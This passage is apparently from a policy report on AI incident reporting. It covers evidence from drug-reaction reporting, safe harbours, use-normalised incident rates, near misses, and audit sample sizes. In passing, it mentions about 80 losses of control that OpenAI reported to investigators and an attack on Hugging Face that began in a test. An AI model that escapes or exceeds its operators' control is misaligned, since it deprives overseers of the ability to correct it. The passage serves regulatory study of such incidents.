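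Developers can also brief officials informally, for example about a new threat, as described by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body. These briefings may warn a government before any harm occurs, but they are useless for counting incidents because the developer chooses what to mention.

### What makes people report more

The best evidence on how to increase reporting comes from health care. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, covers 15 studies with about 62,000 participants.

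| Measure | Studies pooled | Reports, compared with usual practice | 95% interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education session, reminder card and reporting form | 5 | 3.0 times as many | 1.5 to 5.9 | Low |
| Hospital discharge form with questions about drug reactions | 1 | 2.1 times | 1.1 to 3.8 | Low |
| Letters or emails | 2 | 1.3 times | 0.4 to 3.9 | Very low |
| Packages including payments | 2 | 4.3 times | 0.3 to 57 | Very low |

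Five trials in Spain and northern Portugal tested education for doctors and pharmacists and followed them for 13 to 16 months. Reports of serious drug reactions roughly tripled, and reports of previously unknown reactions rose almost fivefold. Payments may work even better than education or may not work at all, since neither of the two studies of payments had a control group. One of them, in China, offered doctors 1% of their salary for reporting and later fined them twice that amount for missing a reaction.

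None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so these may account for some of the increase. But in the education trials, reports in which the drug very likely caused the harm rose 2.5-fold, which suggests that much of the increase was real.

Tripling the number of reports would raise a capture rate of 6% to 18%, which would still leave most harm unreported. A product that causes 40 events a year would have only a 19% chance of reaching ten reports. The regulator would also have to measure the capture rate again after the training, or it could mistake better reporting for more harm. It is unknown whether AI developers' staff would respond to training as doctors did.

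Many proposals for AI incident reporting rely on safe harbours, which protect people or companies from punishment for incidents they report promptly. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports and has received more than two million since 1975. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. But when the American rail regulator set up a similar system, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI, where developers compete intensely, guard technical information and have almost no unionised staff, and GovAI recommends only a pilot programme.

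A safe harbour conflicts with a triggering rule because each report moves a developer closer to the threshold, even if the developer is immune from fines. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, and they suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

A regulator could avoid the conflict by basing the trigger on the audit's estimate of total incidents instead of the number of reports. A developer would then gain nothing by hiding an incident, and the regulator could penalise a large gap between the reports and the estimate. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI. It would work only for incidents common enough to turn up in a sample, so developers would still have a reason to hide rare and severe ones.

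### Counting use as well as incidents

Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator cannot determine the size of a risk from incident reports without also knowing how much people use the product. Developers have been reluctant to provide such figures. In a 2024 transparency index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, developers scored an average of 15% for information about how people used their models, the lowest score for any subject. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests getting the data from organisations that use AI systems, which may have their own audit records.

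Dividing the number of incident reports by use prevents a rule from triggering just because a product has become popular. It does not correct for missing reports, so a developer that reports diligently can still look more dangerous than a rival that reports carelessly.

The choice of unit also matters, because a developer could halve its apparent incident rate by adding millions of trivial tasks, such as suggesting email subject lines. A rate can also fall while the number of victims grows, as probably happened with self-driving cars. A regulator concerned with total harm should therefore keep a threshold for the total as well.

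### One severe event, or a near miss

For severe harm, a regulator can act on a single report instead of waiting for ten. An investigation is a suitable first response because it is much less disruptive than a binding restriction if the report turns out to be wrong. It can also uncover related incidents, as when OpenAI searched its records after the attack on Hugging Face.

GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. It notes that the inquiries into incidents such as the Hugging Face attack were voluntary and limited, and left important questions open. Arnold and Llerena concluded from the same attack that governments need stronger information-sharing requirements (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, is a possible model. It has no power to regulate,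 and Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate.

The brief also recommends reporting near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Near misses are much more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that there may be up to 300 near misses for each harmful event. At 300, there would be about 18 near-miss reports for each harmful event even if only 6% of near misses were reported.

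Gailmard and colleagues, like Bommasani and colleagues, prefer to start with a narrow definition of reportable events, because too many trivial reports can bury the important ones. Their agreement is not independent support, since three of the four people who wrote the Gailmard proposal also worked on the California report. The definition also needs to be clear. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited vague rules by denying that known faults were safety defects. A loophole also exempted American companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, even when the thief had taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

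The events of 2026 support GovAI's broader scope for frontier developers, since California's narrow definition apparently covered none of the best-known incidents. The extra reports need not be overwhelming, as even a small office could handle short notices of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI told investigators about. The California report's suggestion that developers could be exempt from some mandatory reporting if they test their models sufficiently before release also looks unwise, because the Hugging Face attack began in a test.

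The seven recommendations in GovAI's brief would help most with incidents that developers have already noticed. They do not include random audits, so the regulator would still depend on developers to detect incidents.

### Why a low count should not relax regulation

Missing reports can only make harm look rarer than it is, so a regulator should tighten regulation when the count is still high after removing duplicates and allowing for the background rate, but should not relax it when the count is low.

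A count-based rule should therefore not be the only way to start a review. Gailmard and colleagues recommend reviewing reporting requirements periodically, and legislators could also schedule reviews of the regulation itself. If a law required a review every two years, ten reports could bring the next one forward, but a lack of reports could not postpone it.

Developers could fairly object that such a rule only tightens requirements. A regulator can answer this by also relaxing requirements based on audits, provided that the audits are large enough. If auditors find no incidents in 10,000 random logs, the true rate could still be about three per 10,000, or 6,000 incidents in 20 million logs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 logs without finding any incidents.
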